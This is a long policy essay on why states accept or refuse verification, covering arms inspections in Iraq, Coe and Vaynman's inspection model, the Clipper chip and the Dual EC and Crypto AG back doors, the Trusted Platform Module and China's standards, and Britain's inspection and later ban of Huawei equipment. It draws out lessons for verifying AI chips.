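Iraq shows that a monitored state's fear of spying by inspectors can be justified. After the Gulf War of 1991, the Security Council set up a commission, UNSCOM, to find and dismantle Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. The International Atomic Energy Agency handled the nuclear programme with UNSCOM's help. At the same time, the United States was trying to help Iraqis overthrow Saddam Hussein. Coe and Vaynman, drawing on work by Gregory Koblentz, write that the CIA penetrated the inspection teams and reportedly used inspection visits to coordinate with coup plotters.

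The inspectors had good reasons to want access to the places Saddam most wanted closed. His palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, and he lived in them. The Special Security Office was responsible for both concealing the weapons programmes and protecting Saddam. Anyone who learned enough about the office to be sure the programmes had ended would also learn how to get past his guards. Almost all the visits Iraq obstructed were to sites of this kind, and on captured tapes Saddam and his officials discuss how agreeing to the inspectors' requests would endanger the regime.

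Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. Senior American officials took Iraq's obstruction of inspectors as evidence of hidden weapons. Some intelligence analysts suggested that Saddam might be protecting himself instead, but their view did not prevail, and the United States invaded in 2003. The Americans, and possibly the Iraqis, had misread the other side's behaviour. The UN's involvement had not kept the inspections neutral, so a government that calls an inspection proposal a cover for spying can fairly cite this case.

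### Coe and Vaynman's model

Coe and Vaynman argue that states mostly refuse inspection because it reveals too much. Arms races are expensive, so two rivals should both prefer an agreement that gives the same balance of power for less money. The usual explanation for why they don't reach one is fear of cheating, but a state can dispel that fear by allowing inspection.

In the model, country B may arm and country A wants to stop it. In each period B can spend k on a weapons programme, which succeeds with probability λ. If it fails, A detects the attempt with probability τ. Let G be what B gains by succeeding, compared with being punished for cheating, and S the total that both countries save by avoiding conflict. Both discount the future by a factor δ. B will keep its promise if

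δ × [λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ δλG − k

The left side is the most that A can offer as a reward for good behaviour, multiplied by the chance that B would lose the reward by cheating. The right side is B's expected gain from cheating. If satellites and spies make τ high enough, the two can reach what Coe and Vaynman call a closed deal, with no inspectors. Otherwise B has to let inspectors in, which raises τ but may also raise what A could gain by attacking, since A then knows where everything is. An open deal therefore has a further condition. What A could gain by attacking while B is exposed, plus what B could gain by expelling the inspectors and arming, must not exceed what the two have to share.

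In an invented example, δ is 0.95, so a prize of 1 in every period is worth 20 in total. Without a deal the countries fight, which leaves A with 13 and B with 4, so S is 3. Arming costs 0.1 and succeeds one time in five. Success would leave B with 14 instead of 4, so G is 10. The first condition requires A to catch a failed attempt at least 54% of the time. If satellites catch only 30%, a deal requires B to admit inspectors. Under the second condition, the value of attacking to A can rise from 13 to at most about 14.1. (Exposure also shifts the 54% a little.) If the inspectors' notes would make an attack worth 15, there is no deal, even though peace would still leave the two countries with more to share than war.

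In the model, if inspection revealed nothing except cheating, a deal would always be possible, however strong the temptation to cheat, because the parties could raise τ until cheating was no longer worthwhile. Deals therefore fail only because inspection also reveals other information. How much it reveals depends on how closely the forbidden activity resembles permitted ones, how many places inspectors must visit, and which other secrets are kept in the same buildings.

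The pattern also appeared before the Cold War, and in democracies. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which took years to build in plain view, but could not agree to limit aircraft or armies. Britain opposed the inspections those limits would have required because they would have revealed how few weapons it had, which the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard".

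War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* applies the model to AI but warns that the analogy covers method, not strategy. Some nuclear agreements rested on both sides' acceptance of parity, and a race that might give the winner a lasting monopoly offers no comparable basis for restraint. A data centre is a difficult case under the model because forbidden and permitted work run on the same machines, and nearby racks may hold commercial or military secrets. However, it is large and hard to move, like a battleship, which should help with verification.

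### Framing, side information and Sears's great powers

Most of the record before 1986 fits Coe and Vaynman's account better than the framing account. The Soviet government kept calling inspection espionage throughout the 1960s and 1970s, but it signed agreements in 1963 and 1972 because they needed no inspectors. If this language had driven the refusals, it should have hindered verification more generally. Instead, leaders objected to particular kinds of access, and negotiators could work around those objections.

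The INF Treaty fits the model less well. Coe and Vaynman say that both sides came to see the risk of inspection as mild after American engineers had devised narrower procedures. But Gorbachev publicly offered on-site inspection in January 1986, well before the scanner at Votkinsk was under discussion, and his negotiators later proposed more access than the Americans wanted. The Soviet Union's secrets were nearly as valuable as before, but its leaders had stopped believing the people who guarded them. The model treats the danger of exposure as a fixed quantity that both countries know, whereas the Politburo relied on an estimate from generals who had their own reasons to make it high. Security framing can affect such decisions by raising the risk that leaders think they are running.

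That makes the two accounts more compatible than they first appear, but it also makes the model harder to refute, because an analyst could explain any failed negotiation by saying that the parties must have thought the risk severe. Coe and Vaynman guard against this by looking for what officials said privately before the outcome was known, such as a 1951 CIA report that assessed what each side would learn from the other's inspectors. Nobody has comparable documents for a current negotiation.

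Nathan Sears's dissertation seeks to explain why attempts to protect humanity fail. According to its abstract, reproduced in the memorial post *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, three factors decide whether a national or a humanity-wide story prevails among the great powers: the stability of the distribution of power, the influence of each story's domestic advocates, and leaders' beliefs about the threat.

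The Baruch Plan fits this explanation almost perfectly, because power was shifting fast, Stalin wanted parity, and neither he nor Truman put the threat to humanity first. *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats* instead emphasizes policy makers' habit of "eternalizing" such threats, or seeing them as permanent in a system of sovereign states. The two explanations are hard to separate in 1946, since a leader who thinks the bomb is here to stay has a strong reason to want one.

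Sears's theory is an incomplete guide to verification. The agreements with the most intrusive inspections, such as the INF Treaty, came from two rivals who each calculated that inspection served their national interest. Fear of nuclear war helped bring them to negotiate, but it did not settle how they would monitor each other's missile factories. By contrast, in Sears's other historical case, the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, the great powers agreed to give up a whole class of weapons without providing for any inspections, and the Soviet Union went on to build an enormous secret programme. Other governments later drafted an inspection protocol for the convention, but the United States rejected it in 2001, saying that it would put biodefence work and companies' trade secrets at risk and still fail to catch cheats.

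## Encryption and trusted hardware from the Clipper chip to China's own security chips

A reporting feature built into a machine stays there, unlike an arms inspector, and the machine's owner usually cannot see what it does. Governments began arguing in public about such features in April 1993, when the Clinton administration announced the Clipper chip. The chip would encrypt telephone calls well enough to keep out criminals and foreign spies, while giving American police a way to listen.

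The plan was a response to a telephone encryption device that AT&T announced in 1992. The device sat between a telephone's base and its handset and scrambled calls with DES, the standard cipher of the day. Officials worried that criminals would buy it. The cryptographer Matt Blaze recalls in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (2011) that the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications for the United States, hurriedly drew up an alternative. The government persuaded AT&T to use the NSA's chip instead and agreed to buy many of the devices at over $1,000 each, and AT&T recalled the DES version.

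### How the Clipper chip gave police a key

Clipper used Skipjack, a cipher that the NSA had designed and kept secret. Skipjack's keys were 80 bits long, compared with 56 for DES, so an eavesdropper had about 17 million times as many possible keys to try. The government released Skipjack only inside tamper-resistant chips from approved makers, so outsiders could not write a software version.

Each chip left the factory with a serial number and its own permanent key, called the unit key. Two federal agencies would each hold half of every unit key "in escrow", and neither half revealed anything by itself. For each call, the two telephones established a new session key. The sending chip then transmitted a 128-bit Law Enforcement Access Field before the conversation began.

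| Part of the field | Length | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Serial number | 32 bits | Shows police which unit key to request |
| Session key, encrypted with the unit key | 80 bits | Lets whoever has the unit key decrypt the call |
| Checksum | 16 bits | Lets the receiving chip test whether the field is valid |

The chip encrypted the whole field with a "family key" that all such chips shared. Police with a warrant would record the call, decrypt the field with the family key and read the serial number. The agencies would then release their halves of the unit key, which police could use to decrypt the session key and then the call. To stop people from leaving the field out, the receiving chip would not decrypt anything until it had received a valid field.

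### Blaze's attack on the checksum

Blaze worked at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, and the NSA lent him a prototype card that encrypted email and files using a chip closely related to Clipper. He published his findings in *Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard* (1994).

The receiving chip does not have the sender's unit key, so it cannot check whether the 80-bit part of the field really contains the session key. It can check only the 16-bit checksum, which has 65,536 possible values, so about one random 128-bit string in 65,536 will pass. Blaze's program tried random strings on his own card until the card accepted one, which took about 42 minutes on average at 38 milliseconds a try. The recipient's chip would then accept the same string and decrypt the message as usual. Police who decrypted the field would find a correct checksum, but the serial number would be meaningless and the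 key would not decrypt the message.

An AT&T spokesman stressed that 42 minutes is too long to wait for a telephone call to connect, according to an article in the archive of the digital rights group EFF. He added that users of a Clipper telephone could not access the field anyway. But the delay hardly matters for email or stored files, and 60 cards working together would cut it to under 45 seconds. Two people who both wanted to evade the police did not need the search, because each could have their own chip generate a field and feed it back to that chip without sending one.

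The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) replied in 1994 that the design had met its basic objective and that the private sector was free not to use it. A longer checksum would have stopped the search. On the same card, a 32-bit checksum would have taken about five years to defeat, and a 64-bit checksum about 22 billion years. However, the field had no spare room, so adding 64 bits would have meant redesigning much of the system.

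Blaze also pointed out that the police took no part in the call, so they relied on a chip in a suspect's possession to protect their interests. A longer checksum would not solve this problem, which affects any chip that reports on its owner to someone who is absent.

### Why buyers rejected Clipper

The flaw made the front page of the New York Times, but Blaze doubts that it caused Clipper to fail. AT&T was the only company that ever made a full product with the system, even though the government had given others a strong reason to adopt it. American law classed strong encryption as a munition, so manufacturers needed a State Department licence to export it, but they could export Clipper products freely.

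Firms still rejected Clipper, which required a special chip just as software encryption was becoming almost free. Outsiders could not examine the chip's Skipjack algorithm, and a database of everybody's keys would attract thieves.

Foreign buyers also objected that two US government agencies would hold the keys to their calls. American warrant procedures offered little protection to a bank in Frankfurt or a ministry in Jakarta. Some governments objected more to American control of the keys than to escrow itself, and the British government was working on its own scheme in the mid-1990s. American officials lobbied for an international endorsement of key escrow, but the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, did not endorse it in the cryptography guidelines it adopted in March 1997.

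The administration had presented encryption as a danger to law enforcement and national security. Because Clipper was voluntary, the policy needed the consent of equipment makers and their customers, who were its enabling audience. They did not consent, and by the end of the decade the government had given up and relaxed the export rules. The harm it had predicted was slow to appear. Blaze reports that investigators encountered encryption in six of the 3,194 legal wiretaps in 2010, and that it never kept them from the evidence.

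The public at least knew that Clipper had a back door and who held the keys. Three decades later, opponents of an American chip-tracking bill brought up Clipper again.

### Dual EC, Snowden and Crypto AG

The access revealed later had been secret. Encryption depends on random numbers, because anyone who can predict them can work out the keys. In 2006 NIST published a standard with four ways of generating them, one of which, Dual EC, came from the NSA.

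Dual EC uses two fixed points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve. Multiplying such a point by a number is easy, but working backwards from the result to the number is practically impossible. In each round the generator has a secret number r. It outputs most of one coordinate of the point rQ, and it makes its next secret from rP. Suppose that whoever chose the points picked a number d, set P = dQ, and kept d. Then

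d × (rQ) = r × (dQ) = rP

An eavesdropper who knows d can therefore turn one output into the generator's next secret and predict every later output. The generator drops 16 bits of each output, which leaves about 65,536 possibilities to test, as many as Blaze faced with Clipper. Two Microsoft engineers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, pointed this out at a conference in 2007. They could not show that anyone had kept d, since the points look the same whether or not someone did.

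Stronger evidence came from Edward Snowden, a contractor who gave NSA documents to journalists in 2013. The first stories, in June, revealed that the NSA was collecting Americans' telephone records in bulk and, under a programme called PRISM, data from American internet companies. In September the New York Times, the Guardian and ProPublica reported on a programme costing about 250 million dollars a year, whose aims included inserting weaknesses into commercial encryption. The Times linked this programme to the 2006 standard. Within days NIST advised against using Dual EC, and it dropped the algorithm in 2014. In December 2013 Reuters reported that the NSA had paid the security company RSA 10 million dollars to make Dual EC the default in one of its products. RSA denied knowingly putting in a back door. In 2014 the journalist Glenn Greenwald published another Snowden document, which describes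 NSA staff intercepting network equipment on its way to foreign customers and fitting it with implants.

Outsiders can also take over a back door. The American company Juniper used Dual EC in its firewalls with its own point Q. In 2012 intruders replaced that point in the company's source code, and Juniper did not disclose the change until December 2015. If the intruders knew the matching d, they could have decrypted private traffic through the firewalls. This is a much better precedent than Clipper for a government worried that outsiders might take over a reporting device.

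The last of these disclosures, in February 2020, concerned the oldest operation. Drawing on an internal CIA history, the Washington Post and the German broadcaster ZDF reported that the CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service had secretly bought the Swiss company Crypto AG in 1970. Crypto AG sold cipher machines to more than 120 countries, and the two agencies rigged many of the machines so that they could read the messages. The Germans sold their share in the early 1990s, and the CIA continued the operation until 2018. Iran became suspicious and in 1992 arrested one of the company's salesmen, Hans Bühler, who knew nothing of the arrangement. It held him for nine months but kept using the machines.

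The Soviet Union and China never bought Crypto AG's machines. They suspected, correctly but without proof, that the company had links to the West. So when a government refuses hardware on thin evidence, it is hard to conclude that it is arguing in bad faith. The case should also worry anyone who hopes a neutral country could supply verification hardware, since Crypto AG's customers trusted it partly because it was Swiss.

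### The Trusted Platform Module

The closest precedent for a reporting feature in an AI chip is the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a small component found in most personal computers. It stores cryptographic keys and records the software that a computer loads when it starts. Its specification comes from the Trusted Computing Group, an industry consortium whose backers include IBM, Intel, Hewlett-Packard and Microsoft.

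Before each piece of software runs, the computer calculates its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the software. The module then combines that fingerprint with the value already in one of its registers:

new value = hash(old value, fingerprint)

No command can write a chosen value directly into these start-up registers, so malicious software that loads late cannot erase the record of what loaded before it. When a remote computer requests proof, the module signs the current value with a key that never leaves the chip. The remote computer then compares that value with the one approved software would produce. Some AI verification schemes would rely on this process, called attestation, to show what a data centre is running.

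An owner may welcome such a report when it goes to their own company's security team, but less so when someone else decides which software is approved or when the chip's maker has kept a copy of the key.

### China's rules and its own module

China restricted foreign encryption well before Snowden. Regulations issued in 1999 controlled the research, production, sale and use of encryption products. In 2003 the government tried to make a Chinese security standard, WAPI, compulsory for wireless networks, but suspended the plan after foreign protests. In December 2007 it issued specifications for a domestic equivalent of the TPM, known as the TCM. *The Strategy of TC 3.0*, an article in a Chinese Academy of Engineering journal, lists the TCM's use of a nationally designed algorithm among China's achievements.

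A leaked cable from the US Embassy in Beijing (2008) describes negotiations over a related plan to require testing of 13 kinds of security product, from firewalls to smartcard software. An American trade official, Timothy Wineland, warned that publishing the rules would turn a technical matter into a political one. His Chinese counterpart agreed that talks should be "exclusively technical". The director of China's encryption agency, Qiang Zhijun, told Wineland that products could use foreign ciphers if they passed testing, but that her laboratories would have to review the source code whether the ciphers were Chinese or foreign.

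The main obstacle in these talks was inspection, which the Americans resisted. Companies objected that every testing laboratory was affiliated with the Chinese government and that their trade secrets would be at risk, much as American officials had worried about Soviet inspectors at stealth and radar plants. Both governments left the dispute to working-level officials, and in April 2009 China postponed the rules by a year and limited them to government purchases.

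The restriction on dedicated encryption hardware lasted longer. *Introduction to the Commercial Cryptography Scheme in China* (Li and Liu, 2015), a presentation from an independent testing laboratory, reports that no foreign encryption product could lawfully be sold or used in China. The rule covered products whose core function was encryption, such as TPM chips. A certified product had to contain Chinese algorithms and come from a certified manufacturer.

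Two details in the presentation suggest that the rule was partly meant to protect Chinese industry. First, it did not apply to software or firmware, which can contain a back door at least as easily as a chip can. Chinese firms could make security chips, but China could not have replaced Windows or Intel's firmware. Second, the agency that certified products was also responsible for developing new markets for them. Neither detail shows that the security concern was false, since a government may start with the products it can replace.

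### How China voted in 2009 and 2015

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and its sister body for electrical standards, the IEC, adopted version 1.2 of the TPM in 2009. China plausibly opposed the standard, given its own rival specification, but the Trusted Computing Group's (2009) announcement did not include countries' individual votes. According to the standard's foreword (ISO/IEC, 2009), approval required at least 75% of the national bodies voting to be in favor, so China could not have blocked it alone.

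China voted for TPM 2.0, which became an international standard in 2015. The Trusted Computing Group's *TPM 2.0 Library Specification Approved as an ISO/IEC International Standard* (2015) lists 23 approving countries, including China, Russia, the United States and Britain.

Version 1.2 of the TPM standard required particular algorithms, but version 2.0 lets manufacturers choose from a list, which engineers call cryptographic agility. Microsoft's *Governments recognize the importance of TPM 2.0 through ISO adoption* (2015) promoted this mainly as a way to replace algorithms found to be weak. The change also allowed the standard to include three Chinese algorithms: SM2 for signatures and key exchange, SM3 for hashing and SM4 for encrypting data. A Chinese company could now build a chip that met the international standard and used Chinese cryptography.

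In 2015, less than two years after the Snowden stories about weakened encryption, China voted to approve a specification from an American-led consortium. The timing suggests that public alarm about American spying did not determine its position. However, China gave up little by approving the specification, because the vote did not oblige the government to admit any foreign chips.

In August 2013 Germany's information security agency, the BSI, warned that users of Windows 8 computers with TPM 2.0 faced "a loss of control" and that third parties could use the new mechanisms for sabotage, according to Reuters' *Windows 8 PCs vulnerable to cyber threats, warns German agency* (2013). Microsoft replied that manufacturers could sell computers with the TPM turned off. Infosecurity Magazine's *German Federal Government Warns on the Security Dangers of Windows 8* reports a Berlin professor's suggestion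 that someone could intercept the keys in China, where factories made the chips.

The German standards institute, DIN, asked for version 2.0 to be withdrawn. In its ballot comments, DIN (2014) complained that the module would be on when a computer arrived, that owners could not switch it off completely, and that some of its keys were outside their control. It feared that German government systems might come under "alien control". The older standard had met Germany's requirements, and DIN wanted to keep it in force. ISO and the IEC went ahead with the new version but kept the 2009 edition available through 2025 so that countries could adapt their use of the new one to their own security and privacy aims.

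Germany, an American ally, objected to the design because it wanted owners to control the chip, whoever made it. China, an American rival, approved the design but wanted the option of making the chip itself. These positions are hard to explain if alliances decide which technology governments trust.

### What the Chinese ciphers changed

Support for Chinese ciphers improved relations between the standards bodies. In 2016 the Trusted Computing Group held a summit with China's national committee for information security standards, where a director of the Chinese chipmaker Nationz spoke about the SM algorithms in TPM 2.0. An attendee's blog post, *Summary of 2016 International Trusted Computing and Cloud Security Summit*, mentions Chinese servers that supported both the TPM and the TCM. Huawei later joined Lenovo on the Trusted Computing Group's board.

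Market access changed much less. The ban on foreign encryption hardware still applied when Li and Liu gave their presentation in November 2015, months after the vote. A cryptography law in force since January 2020 replaced the general ban with licensing and testing for sensitive products. China nevertheless kept its own module. It issued new technical standards for trusted computing with the TCM in 2020 (*GM/T 0012-2020*) and 2023 (*GM/T 0011-2023*), and in July 2025 its standards committee announced a revision of the rules for servers, according to Digital Policy Alert. The international standard is also under revision. According to DIN's *Informationstechnik* (2026), the project began in May 2026, so the national bodies may soon vote again.

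The test for interpreting refusals applies here because designers had removed one thing that China could object to, the foreign ciphers. China's refusal then narrowed but did not end. Technical risk can explain this, because the maker of a foreign chip could still copy the keys or add a hidden circuit even if the chip ran a Chinese cipher. Industrial interest can also explain it, and the exemption for software and firmware suggests that it was a large part of the reason, though the exemption is not conclusive evidence.

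States sometimes accept a rival's cipher. The body that sets mobile phone standards adopted ZUC, a Chinese algorithm, as an option for 4G networks. Its designers had published it, and they fixed a weakness that outside cryptographers found in a draft. But ISO members voted down WAPI in 2006. InformationWeek reported complaints about intense lobbying during the ballot, and WAPI's sponsors had at first shared the details with only eleven Chinese companies. Secrecy also hurt the Americans. In 2018 ISO experts, including some from countries allied with the United States, rejected two NSA-designed ciphers for small devices. A source at the meeting said the American delegation had refused to supply the usual technical information, according to a WikiTribune story that survives as a forum post, *NSA Encryption Plan for IOT Rejected by ISO*.

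Publishing a cipher lets a rival check the mathematics, and letting the rival build the chip itself removes most of its fear of foreign hardware. These measures may be enough for ordinary computer security, because a Chinese ministry can use a Chinese module to check its own machines and doesn't have to convince an American of the result.

An arms agreement would need the United States to believe what the chip reports. If the chip is made in a Chinese factory with Chinese keys, China has much less reason to fear a back door, but the United States can't be sure that the chip isn't signing false statements. The designers of warhead detectors had the same problem when deciding who should build the device. When each side uses its own cryptography, the inspector has reason to distrust the device instead of the host, and the 2015 vote did not test whether either side would accept the other's signature.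 For AI chips, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests some combination of vetting an existing design, developing a new one together, and using redundant devices or ones that the rival parties design separately.

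## Telecoms since 2010, when Huawei equipment was inspected and then banned

Britain took a larger risk with foreign hardware than China did. It let telephone companies build much of the national network with equipment from the Chinese company Huawei, and from 2010 it had people with British security clearances inspect that equipment. In July 2020 the government banned new Huawei equipment from 5G networks, although the inspectors had never publicly reported finding a back door.

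### A laboratory that Huawei paid for and British intelligence directed

The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre opened in Banbury, Oxfordshire, in November 2010, seven years after Huawei entered the British market. Huawei owned the centre and, as the industry website Commsrisk points out, paid for it. But the centre answered to the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which is part of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency.

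The centre had 38 staff at the end of 2018, according to the HCSEC Oversight Board (2019). They worked for Huawei, but each needed the clearance that Britain requires of its own intelligence officers. GCHQ led the appointment of senior managers. From 2014 the head of the NCSC chaired the oversight board, with a Huawei executive as deputy. Its members included government officials and representatives of telephone companies. The board worked by consensus, but GCHQ could settle any disagreement. Each year the accountants Ernst & Young checked whether the centre could act independently of Huawei's headquarters and found no major problems.

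Huawei still controlled the supply of hardware to the centre. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2021* (2021) records that in 2020 Huawei was late delivering six of the nine pieces of hardware the centre had requested. The board judged that these delays did no harm. It was more worried about a contractual matter that had limited the NCSC's choice of products to test.

The centre's staff could read Huawei's source code and test its equipment on copies of British networks. They aimed to evaluate every relevant product at least once every two years, and completed 39 evaluations in 2018. When the centre moved to a new building that year, British security teams had to approve it for sensitive work, and Huawei had to approve it as a safe place for its code.

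Staff usually reported a flaw to the NCSC, the affected telephone companies and Huawei at the same time. For the most serious flaws, they could delay giving Huawei the details, as they did in 2019. GCHQ also spies on foreign communications, so the flaws could in principle have helped it break into Huawei networks in other countries. In Coe and Vaynman's model, this kind of side information makes inspection too dangerous to accept. Huawei accepted it anyway, presumably because the British market and the reputation that came with British approval outweighed this risk. Huawei was more restrictive at its newer laboratories in Germany and Belgium, which admitted network operators but not intelligence agencies, according to Fortune (2019).

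### Matching source code to running software

Networks run binaries, the machine code that a program called a compiler produces from source code. If Huawei had sent one set of source code to Banbury and built its products from another, the inspection would have been worthless. The centre therefore tried to establish "binary equivalence" by compiling its own binaries from the source code and comparing them with the ones Huawei released from China.

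The two versions can differ, since compilers often record details such as the build time, but someone has to explain every difference. Inspectors also have to trust the compiler. In a 1984 lecture, the programmer Ken Thompson showed how a doctored compiler can insert a back door that doesn't appear anywhere in the source code.

A Trusted Platform Module solves only part of this problem, because it identifies the binary but not the source code behind it. Anyone verifying what a data centre's software does will need to establish both which binary is running and which source code it was built from.

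Huawei's working methods made it very hard to compare its source code with the finished product. The HCSEC Oversight Board found that some of Huawei's compilers could produce different results from the same code, and that the virtual machines on which it built software contained leftovers from earlier jobs. Huawei's headquarters had also been sending Banbury only a subset of the code. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2018* (2018) notes that headquarters had sent everything again by December 2017, and that every new package contained more code than before. The inspectors had been reading incomplete code with no reliable way to check it against the product, though nothing published suggests that Huawei was hiding the rest.

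The table follows the board's annual reports, each of which covers the previous year's work.

| Report | Matching source code to binaries | Overall conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Huawei could not rebuild a product consistently | Risks sufficiently mitigated |
| 2018 | One of four trial products rebuilt | Only limited assurance |
| 2019 | No British network could use that product, and checks on the other three were unfinished | Limited assurance, no material progress |
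| 2020 | Eight builds matched | Limited assurance, limited progress |
| 2021 | Eight builds met the standard, as planned | Known flaws fixed, no overall improvement in quality |

The HCSEC Oversight Board's 2017 report was the last to conclude that the centre had given enough assurance. By 2020 the matching worked for some products, but the Board's *Annual Report 2020* describes it as a bespoke project that Huawei might not sustain. In a well-run company it would be a by-product of ordinary software development.

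### Poor engineering and deliberate sabotage

In 2018 the centre reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues to British operators. One example involved OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library that needs frequent security updates. An early release of Huawei's 4G base station software contained 70 full copies of OpenSSL, in four different versions, and 304 partial copies. A later release had only six full copies, but it still appeared to contain ten publicly known flaws, some dating from 2006.

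Huawei had told its programmers to use safe functions for copying data in memory, because the older ones can let an attacker overwrite parts of a program. The inspectors found lines of code that gave an unsafe function the name of a safe one, so a reviewer who searched for the unsafe name would miss it. The board suspected that some developers were hiding bad habits instead of correcting them.

The NCSC did not believe that the Chinese state had caused these defects, and it repeated this judgement the following year. Huawei (2019) announced that the board had confirmed there were no back doors in its equipment. The board had not confirmed this, and could not have while it was unable to match most of the code to the products. Ciaran Martin, the head of the NCSC, told MPs only that poor engineering is not direct evidence of deliberate back doors.

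Martin's distinction between bad engineering and sabotage matters more for assigning blame than for network security. An intruder can use an accidental flaw as easily as a planted one, and a state that wanted secret access might prefer a flaw that looks like a mistake. The lack of proof that Huawei sabotaged its equipment therefore does not make the equipment safe.

### Two decisions in 2020

On 28 January 2020 the British government decided to keep Huawei in a limited role. Operators had to exclude it from sensitive locations and from the core of their networks, which processes and stores sensitive data. They could use it for up to 35% of the outer network, mainly masts and base stations. The NCSC told the House of Commons Defence Committee that the 35% figure was a judgement, not a scientific calculation, and that cyber security alone could not justify excluding Huawei completely, according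 to the committee's *The Security of 5G* (2020).

American officials rejected the distinction between the core and the outer network, and 42 members of Congress wrote to British parliamentary committees urging a reversal. Many Conservative MPs agreed with them. In March an amendment to remove Huawei by the end of 2022 lost by only 24 votes, although the government had a majority of about 80.

The United States then changed the technical facts by further restricting Huawei's supply of chips. In May 2019 it had put Huawei on its Entity List, which restricts sales of American technology to named companies. Huawei coped by using stockpiles and replacing many American chips with its own designs. On 15 May 2020 the United States extended the restrictions to chips that Huawei designed and other companies made abroad with American tools, which almost every advanced chip factory used.

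A July 2020 NCSC analysis described two consequences for the British inspections. One was that Huawei could no longer lawfully send some products and designs to the Banbury centre, because the centre belonged to Huawei's British subsidiary, which was also on the Entity List. This problem ended on 1 November, when the centre moved to a separate company that was not on the list but was still ultimately owned by Huawei.

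The other, permanent consequence was that Huawei would have to redesign its products around other firms' general-purpose chips, or help to create chips and design tools without American technology, which the NCSC thought would normally take decades. The centre would then have to inspect hurried designs, possibly made with untested tools. The NCSC concluded that it might be impossible to gain confidence in the new equipment.

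On 14 July Oliver Dowden, the minister responsible, banned operators from buying any Huawei 5G equipment after the end of the year and ordered them to remove what they had by 2027. He estimated that the year's decisions would together delay 5G by two to three years and cost up to £2 billion.

### How much the sanctions explain

The sanctions explain the ban on redesigned equipment well. They came between the two decisions, they directly affected the inspectors' work, and the agency that had defended a limited role for Huawei in January changed its advice because of them. *The UK's New Way on Huawei*, from the London defence think tank RUSI, also attributes the reversal more to the sanctions' effect on supply than to a fundamental change in the technical security assessment.

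But ministers went further than the NCSC's analysis required. The agency was still willing to oversee Huawei 5G equipment already in use and any stock left from before the sanctions, and it warned that removing all Huawei equipment from fixed and mobile networks would be much riskier than keeping it. Removing it from 5G alone over seven years is a milder measure, and the fear that Washington might later block repairs gave operators some reason to plan for it. Dowden gave a political reason for the 2027 deadline in the House of Commons' *UK Telecommunications* (2020) debate, saying the government had set a date because MPs had asked for a commitment to remove Huawei altogether. *The U.K. is finally banning Huawei's 5G equipment* (Meyer, 2020) describes the ban as giving in to American pressure and to members of the governing party.

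The sanctions were therefore probably the main reason for the timing and the ban on new designs, while Parliament was the main reason for removing older ones. Without the sanctions, ministers would have had to overrule their own experts or face another rebellion, and it is hard to say which they would have chosen.

The NCSC also made an exception for fibre broadband, where Britain had only two main equipment suppliers, Huawei and Nokia. It was willing to let Huawei keep supplying this equipment for a short transitional period because it judged that dependence on a single supplier would be more dangerous than the new Huawei equipment. China had similarly restricted foreign security chips while exempting foreign software that it could not yet replace. In both cases, the state's treatment of a foreign product depended partly on whether it had an alternative.

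The American decision complicates the three explanations of a refusal. The United States justified its sanctions on national security grounds, but they also created a real technical problem for British inspectors, so Britain could then refuse the equipment on technical grounds. The sanctions made the inspections fail without changing the inspectors' view of Huawei. An agreement on AI chips would face the same danger if inspectors needed parts, tools or designs that a third country could withhold.

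### Who had to be persuaded

American officials and legislators made the most insistent securitizing moves, with support from Conservative MPs. The referent object was usually national security, though some Americans also said Huawei endangered intelligence sharing. The British government denied this, because its secret communications did not use the public 5G network.

Mark Salter distinguishes between the different audiences for a securitizing claim. The technocratic audience here was the NCSC, which agreed that Huawei was risky but said ordinary controls could manage the risk. The enabling audience was Parliament, whose votes the government needed for a planned telecoms security law. Backbenchers accepted that these controls were not enough before the NCSC changed its advice. Hansen and Nissenbaum argued that technical experts can be securitizing actors, but in January 2020 the NCSC's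 experts were resisting securitization.

The measures were only partly exceptional. Ministers gave operators seven years to remove the equipment and sought their new powers through ordinary legislation, which became the Telecommunications (Security) Act in 2021. The act lets ministers order operators to stop using a named supplier, which they could not do before. This is securitization if the test is whether a government can now do something it could not have justified before, though the process was unusually slow and well documented.

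WorldECR (2020) quotes a Chinese government spokeswoman who responded by accusing Britain of "politicizing commercial and technological issues" and warning of greater threats to Chinese investment. She was presumably also addressing other European governments that had not yet decided on Huawei.

### Bans and certification in other countries

In August 2018, Australia excluded Huawei and its Chinese rival ZTE from its 5G networks instead of following Britain's approach. The government named no company in its guidance to operators, but said that suppliers likely to be subject to "extrajudicial directions from a foreign government" could make a 5G network insecure. Laboratory tests could not have answered this objection, because it concerned China's law and government. China's 2023 review of the American memory-chip maker Micron also ended in restrictions without published technical evidence.

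Sweden banned Huawei and ZTE from its 5G networks in October 2020. The chief executive of Ericsson, a Swedish competitor, publicly opposed the ban, probably because he feared losing sales in China. His opposition suggests that Sweden's motive was not to protect a national champion. Britain had no large manufacturer of mobile network equipment to protect.

France and Germany preferred to judge equipment case by case. A 2019 French law required operators to obtain authorisation for sensitive equipment, for at most eight years at a time. Germany's 2021 law combined technical certification with a declaration by the manufacturer that it was trustworthy, and let the government prohibit critical components. But in July 2024, without publishing evidence of a back door, the German government agreed with operators that they would remove Huawei and ZTE components from the core of their networks by the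 end of 2026 and replace the two companies' management software in the rest of the network by the end of 2029.

The European Union began by recommending restrictions on high-risk suppliers in its 5G "toolbox" of January 2020, but it left each member state to decide which suppliers were high-risk. By June 2023 only ten of the 27 had used their powers to restrict or exclude such suppliers, and the European Commission urged the others to act, saying that Huawei and ZTE posed materially higher risks than their competitors. In *How Domestic Institutions Shape the Global Tech War*, Bradford, Li and Waxman find a similar pattern in EU chip policy, which relies largely on national solutions while the Union tries to replace them with a common strategy.

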